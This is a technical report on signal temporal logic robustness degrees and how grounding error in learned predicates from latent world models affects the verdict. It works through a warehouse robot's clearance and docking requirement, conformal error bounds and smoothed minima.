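# Signal temporal logic robustness and safety margins for learned predicates

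## Temporal specifications, learned predicates and grounding error

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities change over time. For example, a voltage must settle before a deadline, a car must keep its distance, or a robot must reach a shelf within a minute. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, records or simulates the quantities, and uses a program to check whether they satisfy it. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, developed the logic for analog circuits and tried it on simulation traces from a flash memory and a DDR2 memory interface.

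Roboticists have since adopted STL, but they face a problem that circuit designers mostly do not. A circuit simulator outputs the voltage itself, whereas a robot with a camera has to use a trained network to estimate the quantity in the requirement, such as the distance to the nearest person, from an image. That estimate may be off by two centimetres in one frame and twenty in the next, so roboticists need to know how large the error can be before the verdict on the formula is no longer trustworthy.

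### Signals, predicates and temporal operators

A signal, or trace, is a sequence of values over time. A predicate function h takes the state at one instant and returns a real number, and the predicate holds at that instant when h is at least 0. "The clearance d is at least 0.5 m" becomes h = d − 0.5. "The distance g to the dock is at most 0.3 m" becomes h = 0.3 − g, with the sign reversed so that larger values are still better. Evaluating the predicates at every instant, a step Ničković calls Booleanization, turns a real-valued signal into a sequence of true and false values. The rest of the true-or-false version of the logic operates on that sequence.

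Formulas combine predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and three temporal operators, each with an interval [a,b] counted from the current time t. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the discrete-time version, in which the operators mean the following.

- G[a,b] φ ("always") holds at t if φ holds at every step from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") holds at t if φ holds at one or more steps from t + a to t + b.
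- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") holds at t if ψ holds at some step t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every step from t up to and including t′.

"Until" is the basic operator, and the other two are defined from it. F φ is "true until φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds if its negation never does. Conventions for "until" vary slightly. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) requires φ only up to the step before t′, which matters when φ fails at the moment ψ becomes true.

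Much of the logic's usefulness comes from nesting its operators. Ničković gives a stabilization property for a signal x with a trigger: |x| always stays below 6, and whenever the trigger rises, |x| drops below 1 within 600 time units and then stays there for at least 300. The second half needs an "always" inside an "eventually", F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). A program may need 900 time units of recording after the trigger to check this, because the drop may come as late as 600 units after the trigger and |x| must then stay below 1 for another 300.

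### A warehouse robot

One example will serve throughout. A warehouse robot must always keep an edge-to-edge clearance d of at least 0.5 m from people, and it must come within 0.3 m of its dock within 5 seconds:

G[0,5](d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,5](g ≤ 0.3)

"Edge-to-edge" distance is measured from the robot's outer edge to the nearest point of the nearest person's body, and g is the remaining distance to the dock. A trained network estimates both distances from the robot's camera images once a second.

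| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of d (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| d ≥ 0.5? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading of g (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| g ≤ 0.3? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The formula is true on these readings because all six entries in the row for d are yes, as "always" requires, and the row for g has a yes at the final second, which is enough for "eventually".

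If the designer had instead written (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3), the formula would also be true here, but it would require clearance only until the robot docks. Had the robot docked at second 3 and a person brushed past it at second 4, the "until" formula would still be true and the original one false.

A verdict of "true" doesn't show how close the signal came to violating the specification. The lowest clearance reading is 0.7 m, at second 3. A reading of 0.51 m would have given the same verdict, while 0.49 m would have reversed it. Ničković makes the same point with the property "x is always above 0". Two signals can be nearly identical under any sensible distance measure, yet one satisfies the property and the other violates it. To deal with threshold crossings that a simulator might miss, he built safety margins into the predicates. The quantitative semantics of STL makes such margins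 computable by returning a number, the robustness degree, instead of true or false.

### Why the clearance has to come from a latent state

In early work that combined STL with learned models, the predicates did not have to be learned. Kapoor and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a system moves, then searched for actions whose predicted trajectory best satisfied an STL formula. For a pole balanced on a cart, the formula was G(|x| < 0.1 ∧ |θ| < 12°), where x is the cart's displacement and θ is the pole's angle. The network might predict x and θ badly, but both are entries of the state vector, so the predicates could be computed from it directly.

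A latent world model is a trained model of an environment that works on an internal vector, the latent state, instead of named physical variables. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes its two parts. An encoder maps an observation o, such as a camera image, to a latent state z = E(o), and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. The encoder can be a large pretrained vision network, or it can be trained together with the dynamics model. In both cases, training shapes the coordinates of z, and no designer assigns them a meaning. In one of the systems in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), z has 544 coordinates.

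None of the latent state's 544 numbers is the distance to the nearest person, and no one can write down a formula to extract it, because the person may be half behind a pallet, bending, or pushing a trolley. So the designer trains a further function, the learned predicate ĥ(z), to estimate the true h from the latent state z. Its training data pair latent states with the true physical state, as measured by a simulator or a second sensor. Sometimes the data contain only a failure label for each time step, as in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), and then the output need not be in metres. The warehouse readings are the simple case, in which ĥ is trained on measured distances.

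### Grounding error

The grounding error is the learned predicate's value minus the true predicate's value in the same physical state:

e = ĥ(z) − h(x), with z = E(o) and o the observation made in state x.

Suppose a laser scanner on the wall measured the clearance at second 3 as 0.45 m, while the network estimated 0.7 m. Then ĥ = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, h = 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and e = +0.25. The threshold of 0.5 cancels, so the grounding error equals the error in the distance. For the dock predicate, h = 0.3 − g, so the grounding error is the distance error with its sign reversed. A robot that reads 0.05 m when it is 0.35 m away has a grounding error of +0.30. In both cases a positive error makes the situation look better than it is, and either error alone would make the verdict "true" wrong.

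Some grounding error comes from a poorly trained ĥ, and more data or a bigger network may reduce it, but some comes from information missing from the latent state. If two physical states produce the same latent state, ĥ returns the same number for both, however well it was trained. If their true values differ by 0.4 m, the error in at least one of them is 0.2 m or more. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, distinguish two ways this information can be lost. The encoder may drop something that the image contained, such as a small figure at the end of an aisle, which a second encoder trained for safety could recover. Or the image may never have contained it, for example because the person stood behind a rack, in which case no encoder working from that image can recover it.

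Kim and colleagues tested how a missing quantity, in this case temperature, affects a safety controller on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. Wax at 70 °C and wax at 74 °C can look much the same to an ordinary camera. A controller built on a world model with colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the controller with colour images alone failed in 85% of trials.

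### A wrong label has no size

Setting a safety margin for a learned predicate requires knowing the size of its grounding errors, which its misclassification rate does not measure. Suppose the predicate requires at least 0.5 m of clearance, and the network wrongly reports adequate clearance in two frames. In the first it estimates 0.51 m when the true clearance is 0.49 m, and in the second it estimates 0.7 m when the true clearance is 0.45 m. Each counts as one wrong label, but the grounding errors are 0.02 m and 0.25 m, and a 0.05 m margin would have caught only the first. A large error can also leave the label correct, as when the network estimates 2.0 m for a true clearance of 1.2 m.

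The share of labels a classifier gets right can also overstate how well it distinguishes safe from unsafe cases. In the wax experiment, a linear classifier on the encoded colour images got 87% of the labels right, but the average of its accuracies on the safe and unsafe classes was 62.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often a learned predicate was wrong and how large the underlying position errors were. A simulated arm pushes a cube across a grid of 13.3 cm cells whose centre cell is forbidden, and trained probes (small networks that read a quantity off the latent state) estimate the cube's position. The planner then reasons over true-or-false facts such as "the cube is in cell 4", using a legal logic rather than STL. For the agent that treats the rules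 as binding, a rule ordering the cube out of the forbidden cell fired 129 times, and in 68 of those the cube was not there. Those counts alone don't show how to correct the problem. The position errors are more useful: the mean was 3.1 cm, the 90th percentile 6.7 cm and the 99th 19.0 cm, which is wider than a cell. When the planner treated the cube as 4 cm larger than it was, the share of runs that kept the cube out of illegal cells rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, compared with 93% for a planner given the true positions. The 4 cm margin therefore absorbed most of the errors, but it is too small to cover an error of 19 cm.

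### Misreading the present and mispredicting the future

Those distances mix two errors, because the probes were reading latent states that the world model had predicted before the push. A robot that plans ahead does this all the time. It imagines the latent state k steps on, call it ẑ, and applies ĥ to that. The total error then splits in two:

ĥ(ẑ) − h(x) = [ĥ(ẑ) − ĥ(z)] + [ĥ(z) − h(x)]

Here x is the physical state actually reached and z is the encoding of the camera image of that state. The first bracket is the effect of the world model's prediction error on the predicate, and the second is the grounding error. The two can add up or partly cancel, so we cannot tell from Waldner and colleagues' mean of 0.031 m how good the probes were by themselves.

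Either error can be large while the other is small. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the world model predicted spills poorly even though the classifier detected them accurately. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice, and spilling counted as failure. A classifier using colour images recognised spills that had already happened with 99.4% accuracy. But for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor on the finger, the model made that mistake on only one sequence.

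Comparing predicted with observed latent states, a common check on world models, can miss growing grounding error. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. Safety depends on both through h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, with ℓ positive. If the system starts with x₁ = 0, a small positive x₂ and no control input, x₁ stays at 0, so the latent state never changes and the world model predicts it exactly. Meanwhile, x₂ grows exponentially and h falls without limit. Any predicate learned on this latent state returns a constant value, so its grounding error grows as fast as h falls, while the prediction error stays at zero. The system is artificial and its hidden variable is unstable by design, but it shows that low prediction error does not guarantee low grounding error.

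In the warehouse example the network reads frames that the camera has really taken, so all the error in the table is grounding error.

### Turning measured errors into a bound

A designer rarely knows the largest possible grounding error, but can usually measure errors on held-out cases where a second sensor supplies the truth. Split conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound for the next case. The designer trains the network on one part of the data, sets n other cases aside and computes a score on each, such as |ĥ − h|. The designer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one of rank ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where α is the accepted chance of failure and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05 the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the 95th smallest error becomes the error bound ε. If the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint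 ranking, it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The places are equally likely if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if the designer calibrates in an empty warehouse at night and then drives the robot through the day shift. The method assumes nothing else about the network or the shape of its errors, though with fewer than 19 scores it gives no finite bound at α = 0.05. As Lindemann and colleagues stress, the 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, and a designer has only one calibration set. For continuous scores, they give the distribution of the coverage that a single fixed set achieves. With 99 scores it is a Beta(95, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.95 and a standard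 deviation of about 0.02, so an unlucky set could leave the real coverage nearer 91%.

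## How the robustness degree is computed and what it means

An error bound on the readings becomes useful once it can be compared with the robustness degree. STL's quantitative semantics computes that degree by evaluating the same formula in the same order as the true-or-false version, except that it passes numbers instead of truth values from step to step.

### From true and false to numbers

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, make the change look very small. They write true as +1 and false as −1. "And" is then the minimum of two values, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is a change of sign. "Always" is an "and" over many instants, so it is also a minimum, and "eventually" is a maximum. In the true-or-false version, a program takes the sign of the predicate function h at each instant and feeds +1 or −1 into these operations. In the quantitative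 version it feeds in h itself. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness degree of formula φ at time t. The rules are:

- Predicate: ρ = h(x) for the state x at time t.
- ¬φ: ρ = −ρ(φ, t).
- φ ∧ ψ: the minimum of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- φ ∨ ψ: the maximum of the two.
- G[a,b] φ: the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ: the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same instants.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: for each t′ from t + a to t + b, take the minimum of ρ(ψ, t′) and every ρ(φ, t″) from t up to t′. The result is the maximum of these minima.

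The "until" rule treats each t′ as a candidate for the moment when ψ comes true. It scores each candidate by its lowest robustness value and takes the highest of these scores. Many other robustness scores exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the max/min rules as the most common choice in testing and monitoring.

For the warehouse robot, the predicate values are as follows.

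| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, d − 0.5 (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Dock, 0.3 − g (m) | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the clearance row, which is 0.2 at second 3. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the dock row, which is 0.25 at second 5. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so ρ = 0.2. The "until" version of the requirement also scores 0.2, because its best candidate is second 5, where the dock value is 0.25 and the lowest clearance value so far is 0.2. Every earlier candidate has a negative dock value.

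Nested operators are evaluated from the inside out. Suppose the robot must also stay at the dock for one second after it arrives, F[0,4] G[0,1] (g ≤ 0.3). The inner "always" takes the smaller of each pair of consecutive dock values, which gives −2.7, −1.9, −1.2, −0.6 and −0.1. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, −0.1. The run violates this stricter requirement by 0.1 m because the robot was still 0.4 m from the dock at second 4.

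A positive ρ means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative ρ means that the trace violates it. If ρ is exactly 0, the trace could do either. For example, when the clearance d is exactly 0.5 m, the predicate d ≥ 0.5 is true and its negation is false, but both have a ρ of 0.

### Distance to the nearest trace with the other verdict

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) explain why the robustness degree can be called a margin. They worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which each basic proposition stands for a set of states.

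Their exact measure of closeness is a signed distance, where the distance between two traces is the largest gap between them at any instant. If a trace satisfies the formula, its score is its distance to the nearest trace that violates the formula. If it violates the formula, its score is minus its distance to the nearest trace that satisfies it.

The exact distance is rarely practical to compute because it requires a description of every trace that satisfies the formula. For a sampled trace of finite length, a program could in principle list every pattern of true and false predicates over time, keep those that satisfy the formula and measure the distance to each. The warehouse run has two predicates and six instants, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, but a minute of readings at one per second would give about 10³⁶.

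The recursive rules need only one pass through the formula. Fainekos and Pappas call the exact distance the "robustness degree" and the recursive result the "robustness estimate". Most later work on STL computes the recursive result, which is what ρ and "robustness degree" mean in this report. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the size of ρ never exceeds the exact distance, provided that each predicate value is a signed distance (the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the predicate changes its truth value). Under this condition, the recursion can understate how safe a trace is but can't overstate it.

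The robustness degree ρ can greatly understate the exact distance to violation. No perturbation can falsify (x ≥ 0) ∨ (x ≤ 0), since every number satisfies at least one side, so the exact distance is infinite. But at x = 0.1 the two sides score 0.1 and −0.1, and ρ is the larger score, 0.1. At x = 0, ρ is 0. The recursion measures the distance to the edge of each set separately and does not account for another set beginning where the first one ends.

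Ordinary formulas can have the same problem. Fainekos and Pappas consider a two-sample signal that must stay between 1 and 2 until it enters the range from 0 up to, but not including, 1. (In their version of "until", the waiting condition need not hold at the moment of entry.) The signal starts at 1 and then moves to 0.5. Small changes to the first sample don't break the requirement, because a slightly lower value would already be in the target range and a slightly higher one would still be in the waiting range. The smallest change that breaks it moves the second sample by 0.5, so the exact distance is 0.5. But the recursive rules return 0, because the first sample lies on the edge of both ranges and scores 0 for each.

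The gap arises because "or", "eventually" and "until" all take a maximum. Fainekos and Pappas show that the two measures agree for satisfied formulas built only from "and" and "always", with any negations applied directly to predicates. The measures also agree for the warehouse formula, even though it contains an "eventually". The smallest change that falsifies the formula is lowering the clearance at second 3 by 0.2 m. Making the docking fail would take a change of 0.25 m at second 5.

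### The tube around a trace

The margin |ρ| is the half-width of a band, or tube, around the observed trace. Every trace that stays strictly inside this tube at every instant has the same verdict. For the warehouse robot, all the distances could be wrong at once by any amount less than 0.2 m without changing the verdict. If every clearance were 0.19 m smaller and every dock distance 0.19 m larger, the lowest clearance would be 0.51 m and the final distance to the dock 0.24 m, and the robot would still have met both requirements. A change of 0.21 m at second 3 alone could bring the clearance down to 0.49 m and reverse the verdict.

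A signal can leave the tube without changing the verdict, because the tube has the same width everywhere and the moment with the least margin determines that width. For example, the clearance at second 0 could fall from 2.0 m to 0.6 m without breaking any rule.

The tube's units depend on how the designer wrote the predicates. In STL, h can be any real-valued function, and its value need not be a distance in the state space. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) uses the predicate function x₁ − x₂ + 1 as an example. A state where this function equals 2 is √2, or about 1.41, from the nearest state where it equals 0. A tube of radius 2 would therefore be too wide, and the guarantee from Fainekos and Pappas would fail. Dividing the function by √2, the length of its coefficient vector (1, −1), turns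 it into a signed distance and restores the guarantee.

Donzé and Maler avoid this difficulty by measuring the tube in predicate values. If ρ = r > 0, then any trace whose predicate values differ from the observed ones by less than r at every instant has the same verdict. This holds for any predicate function h. It is also more convenient for a learned predicate, because the grounding error is a difference between predicate values.

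Neither tube covers shifts in time. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some point in an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, another spikes briefly, and the third rises just before the interval ends. All three reach the same peak and so have the same ρ, although a slight delay would make the third one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate measure, time robustness, for such delays.

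### Units decide which predicate counts

"And" and "or" compare the values of different predicates, and these may be in different units. Suppose the warehouse robot must also stay at least 2 s from contact with a person at its current speed, and the lowest such reading in the run is 2.1 s. The clearance has 0.2 m to spare and the time to contact has 0.1 s. The minimum is 0.1, but only because the designer chose to record one quantity in metres and the other in seconds. (The dock term is larger than the clearance term in every row below, so the table leaves it out.)

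| Scale | Clearance | Time to contact | ρ | Deciding predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and seconds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | time |
| Metres and milliseconds | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | clearance |
| Fraction of the threshold (0.5 m, 2 s) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | time |
| Multiples of a typical error (0.1 m, 0.02 s) | 2 | 5 | 2 | clearance |

Multiplying a predicate by a positive constant never changes its sign, so all four rows give the verdict "satisfied". It does change the size of ρ, and with it the moment or quantity that the designer would try to improve. The last two rows both remove the units, but they differ on which requirement is closer to failing, because a small fraction of a threshold may still be many times the likely error. The logic doesn't determine how many seconds of warning are equivalent to a metre of distance, so someone has to decide.

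Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They study falsification, in which a program searches for an input that makes a simulated system break its specification, usually by changing the input in whatever direction lowers ρ. One of their formulas requires a car's speed to exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm. At each instant the score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm and 10 km/h these are 1500 and −10, so the score is 1500. Small changes in speed don't affect it, so the search gets no information about the speed half of the formula. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times worse.

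Replacing maximum and minimum with addition and multiplication, as some earlier work did, doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues' program avoids combining the two values during the search by working on one part of the formula at a time. It chooses the next part with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards. The program scores each part by how far the search has lowered its robustness relative to that part's own earlier values. In their experiments, changing the units hardly affected performance.

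Squashing the values is a simpler remedy that limits outliers, but it doesn't change which predicate decides the score. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) considers signals that mostly stay between −3 and 3. For these, x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are both practically always false, but one scores about −10 and the other about −10 million. Such outliers disrupt the training of a model that predicts robustness, so the paper passes each predicate value through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh preserves order and turns −a into −tanh(a), it commutes with minimum, maximum and negation. Applying it to every predicate therefore gives exactly tanh(ρ), and the same predicate decides the score. To change which one decides, a designer has to divide the predicates by different scales first.

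### Averages can hide a violation

A minimum depends only on the worst moment. A robot that stays 0.7 m from people for the whole run gets the same clearance score as one that comes that close for a single second. The minimum also complicates planning. Even for a linear system with linear predicates, finding the plan with the highest ρ requires a mixed-integer program, an optimization over both continuous and whole-number variables, which can be very slow to solve.

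Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with the mean over time. When the formula contains no "or", they can then plan with a convex quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently. But a positive mean doesn't guarantee that the rule held throughout. If the clearance at second 3 were 0.4 m instead of 0.7 m, the robot would have broken the 0.5 m rule, and the clearance row would be 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.1. Its minimum is −0.1, but its mean is 4.4/6, or about 0.73. "And" still takes the minimum in their version, so the whole formula scores 0.25, the dock's value, despite the violation.

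Averaging also makes the score depend on how the designer words the requirement. "The clearance is always at least 0.5 m" means the same as "it is not the case that the clearance is eventually below 0.5 m". Under this definition, "eventually" still takes a maximum, so the second wording scores −0.1 on the altered run, while the first scores 0.73.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore add a constraint that the predicates must hold at every required instant, and use the average only to choose among plans that meet it. They compare the two approaches on a pair of water tanks, where the pump has a limited supply and the level in the first tank must be at least 1 during two time windows. The first plan, which maximizes the minimum margin, keeps the level at least 0.215 above the limit. The second, which maximizes the average, keeps the water higher for much of the windows, but the level touches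 the limit at 216 seconds, so the plan's robustness degree is 0. A small disturbance at that moment could push the level below the limit under the second plan but not the first, although the second plan can tolerate a larger disturbance between 150 and 200 seconds. They suggest that the minimum may suit safety-critical systems better. For the warehouse this seems clearly right, since extra clearance at second 0 doesn't protect a person whom the robot passes too closely at second 3.

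### Smoothed minima and their approximation error

Gradient-based planners have a further difficulty with the exact minimum. In the warehouse run, a small change in any reading except the clearance at second 3 leaves ρ at 0.2, so the gradient gives the planner no reason to improve the others. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, compare smooth substitutes that respond to every value. The best known is the log-sum-exp function. For m values a₁, …, aₘ and a positive constant k, the smoothed minimum is

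smin = −(1/k) log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. To find its error, let a_min be the smallest value. Its term, e^(−k·a_min), is the largest in the sum. The sum is therefore at least as large as that one term and at most m times as large:

e^(−k·a_min) ≤ e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ) ≤ m·e^(−k·a_min).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −k, which reverses the inequalities, gives

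a_min − log(m)/k ≤ smin ≤ a_min.

The smoothed minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most log(m)/k below it. By the same argument with the signs reversed, the smoothed maximum, (1/k) log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)), is never below the true maximum and is at most log(m)/k above it.

With k = 10 per metre, the bound for six readings is log(6)/10, or about 0.18 m. The actual error for the clearance row is only about 0.014 m, since the smoothed minimum is 0.186 m and the exact minimum is 0.2 m. The error reaches the bound only when all the values are equal. In the gradient, the reading at second 3 now has a weight of about 87%, the one at second 2 has about 12%, and the others make up the rest. A larger k reduces the error but concentrates nearly all of the weight on second 3 again. Because k is measured per unit of the predicate, changing metres to centimetres without changing k has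 the same effect as increasing k. Welikala and colleagues point out that different parts of a formula can use different values of k, which helps when the parts are on different scales.

A smoothed maximum that is too high can make a failure look like a success. Suppose the robot stops 0.35 m from its dock and all six dock readings are 0.35 m. Each predicate value is −0.05, so the exact maximum is also −0.05. The smoothed maximum is −0.05 + 0.18 = 0.13, which wrongly indicates that the robot has docked.

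Welikala and colleagues also consider a weighted average of the values, with weights that favour the largest value for a maximum or the smallest for a minimum. An average cannot lie outside the range of its values, so this approximation never overestimates a maximum or underestimates a minimum. The approximation chosen for each operation determines what one can prove from the sign of the final score. The table assumes that any negation in a formula applies directly to a predicate.

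| Minimum | Maximum | Does a positive score prove satisfaction? | Does a negative score prove violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | yes | yes |
| Mean over time in "always" | Exact | no | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | no | no |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted average | yes | no |
| Weighted average | Log-sum-exp | no | yes |
| Weighted average | Weighted average | no | no |

A planner that needs a safe plan would use log-sum-exp for the minimum and the weighted average for the maximum, since both underestimate the true value. Falsification needs the reverse combination, so that a negative score is a real violation.

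The error bounds of nested operators add up. Welikala and colleagues compute the total by taking the largest error bound among the branches at each "and" or "or" and adding that operator's own error. If the warehouse formula uses log-sum-exp throughout with k = 10, its smoothed score can exceed ρ by up to 0.18 m, all from "eventually". It can fall short of ρ by up to 0.25 m, with 0.18 m from "always" and 0.07 m from the "and" that joins the two halves.

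A designer who uses the smoothed score in place of ρ must add to any safety margin the most by which that score can exceed ρ. To ensure that ρ is at least 0.1 m, the smoothed score must be at least 0.28 m. The warehouse run scores 0.14, so this test would reject it, although its exact ρ is 0.2. With k = 100, the addition shrinks to about 0.02 m. A planner can also search with the smoothed score and then compute ρ for the finished plan with the exact minimum and maximum. This takes one more pass through the formula, and the approximation error no longer affects the verdict.

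## How predicate error carries through to the verdict

When the minimum and maximum are exact, the error in the robustness degree is never larger than the largest grounding error among the predicate values used to compute it, however many operators the formula has. Smoothing error, in contrast, builds up from one operator to the next.

### Why the error does not grow

Let ρ̂ be the robustness degree computed from the learned predicates ĥ, and let ρ be the degree that the true predicates h would give on the same run. If |ĥ − h| ≤ ε for every predicate at every instant used to evaluate the formula, then |ρ̂ − ρ| ≤ ε.

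The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a single predicate, the claim is the assumption itself. The inductive step is to show that each rule for building a larger formula preserves the bound.

"Not" changes the sign of both numbers, and −ρ̂ and −ρ are exactly as far apart as ρ̂ and ρ.

For a minimum, let â₁, …, âₘ be the computed values and a₁, …, aₘ the true ones, with each pair at most ε apart. Let aⱼ be the smallest true value. Then

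min(â₁, …, âₘ) ≤ âⱼ ≤ aⱼ + ε = min(a₁, …, aₘ) + ε.

So the computed minimum is at most ε too high. Swapping the computed and true values in this argument shows that it is also at most ε too low. The same holds for a maximum, which is minus the minimum of the negated values. "And" and "always" are minima, "or" and "eventually" are maxima, and "until" is a maximum of minima. Every rule therefore preserves the bound.

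If six readings are each 0.1 m too high, their minimum is also 0.1 m too high, while their sum is 0.6 m too high.

Only the instants within the formula's horizon matter. Lindemann and Dimarogonas compute this horizon from the inside out. A predicate has length 0, each temporal operator with interval [a,b] adds b, and "and" takes the longer of its two sides. The warehouse formula has a horizon of 5 seconds, so its two predicates and six instants give twelve readings that must all be within ε.

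### The acceptance rule and its premise

Since ρ is at least ρ̂ − ε, a designer who wants to be sure that ρ is not negative can accept a run only if ρ̂ ≥ ε. The warehouse run has ρ̂ = 0.2 m. If the readings are always within 0.15 m of the truth, the true robustness is at least 0.05 m and the designer can accept the run. If they are only within 0.25 m, the designer must reject it.

When ρ̂ equals ε, the rule guarantees only that ρ ≥ 0. This is enough for the warehouse formula, because a predicate holds when its value is 0 and the formula contains no negations. If a formula does contain negations, the designer should require ρ̂ > ε. The designer cannot relax the rule without knowing more about the errors, because if every reading in the warehouse run were exactly ε too high, ρ would equal ρ̂ − ε.

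The rule requires the error bound to hold at all the relevant instants together, which is a stronger condition than holding at each one with high probability. If each of the twelve warehouse readings had a 95% chance of being within ε, and the errors were independent, the chance that all twelve were within ε would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. One way to get a bound for the whole run is to calibrate on whole runs, using the largest error in each run as its score.

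A large error in a reading with plenty of margin, such as the clearance at second 0, may not affect the verdict. But the designer doesn't know in advance which readings will decide the verdict, and those readings aren't a random sample. "Eventually" takes the highest value, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. If the robot stops 0.35 m from its dock and stays there, a single reading that is 0.1 m too short makes it look docked, and a longer time window gives this more chances to happen. "Always" takes the lowest value, so its result tends to be too pessimistic.

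### Which direction of error is dangerous

The bound |ĥ − h| ≤ ε limits errors in both directions, but a wrong verdict of "satisfied" usually requires errors in one direction. In the warehouse formula, raising a predicate value can never lower the robustness, so underestimates cannot cause a false "satisfied". A network that underestimated every clearance by a metre would make the designer reject good runs but would never make a bad run look acceptable.

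A one-sided error bound is enough. If no reading is more than ε too high, the true predicate values are at least as high as the readings minus ε. Subtracting ε from every reading lowers each minimum and maximum by exactly ε, so the formula's score falls to ρ̂ − ε. The true robustness is therefore at least that high, ρ ≥ ρ̂ − ε, and ρ̂ > ε proves satisfaction. A verdict of "violated" requires the opposite bound. If no reading is more than ε too low, ρ̂ < −ε proves a violation.

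Negation swaps the two directions. Take the rule that whenever a person is within 1 m, the robot must move at no more than 0.3 m/s:

G((1 − d ≥ 0) → (0.3 − v ≥ 0))

"If p then q" means "not p, or q", so the first predicate, 1 − d, is negated and the second, 0.3 − v, is not. Suppose the person is 0.9 m away, the network estimates 1.1 m, and the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s. The true value of 1 − d is 0.1, but the network's value is −0.1. This underestimate makes the rule appear not to apply, so the speeding robot passes. An overestimate of 1 − d would not have let it pass. For the speed predicate, the dangerous error is an overestimate of 0.3 − v, which happens when the robot's speed reading is too low.

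A designer can find a predicate's polarity by rewriting each "if p then q" as "not p, or q" and then counting the negations that apply to the predicate. If the count is even, overestimating the predicate's value can make a verdict of "satisfied" wrong. If it is odd, underestimating the value can. Polarity applies to the predicate's value, which may rise or fall as the physical quantity increases. If the camera reads a person as too far away, it overestimates d − 0.5 and underestimates 1 − d, so the same mistake is dangerous in both formulas. If a predicate appears with both polarities, the designer has to bound its error in both directions.

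### Interval STL

A single ε for the whole formula has to cover its least accurate predicate, even if that predicate has a large margin. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) replaces each predicate value with an interval that contains the true value and whose width can vary by predicate and over time.

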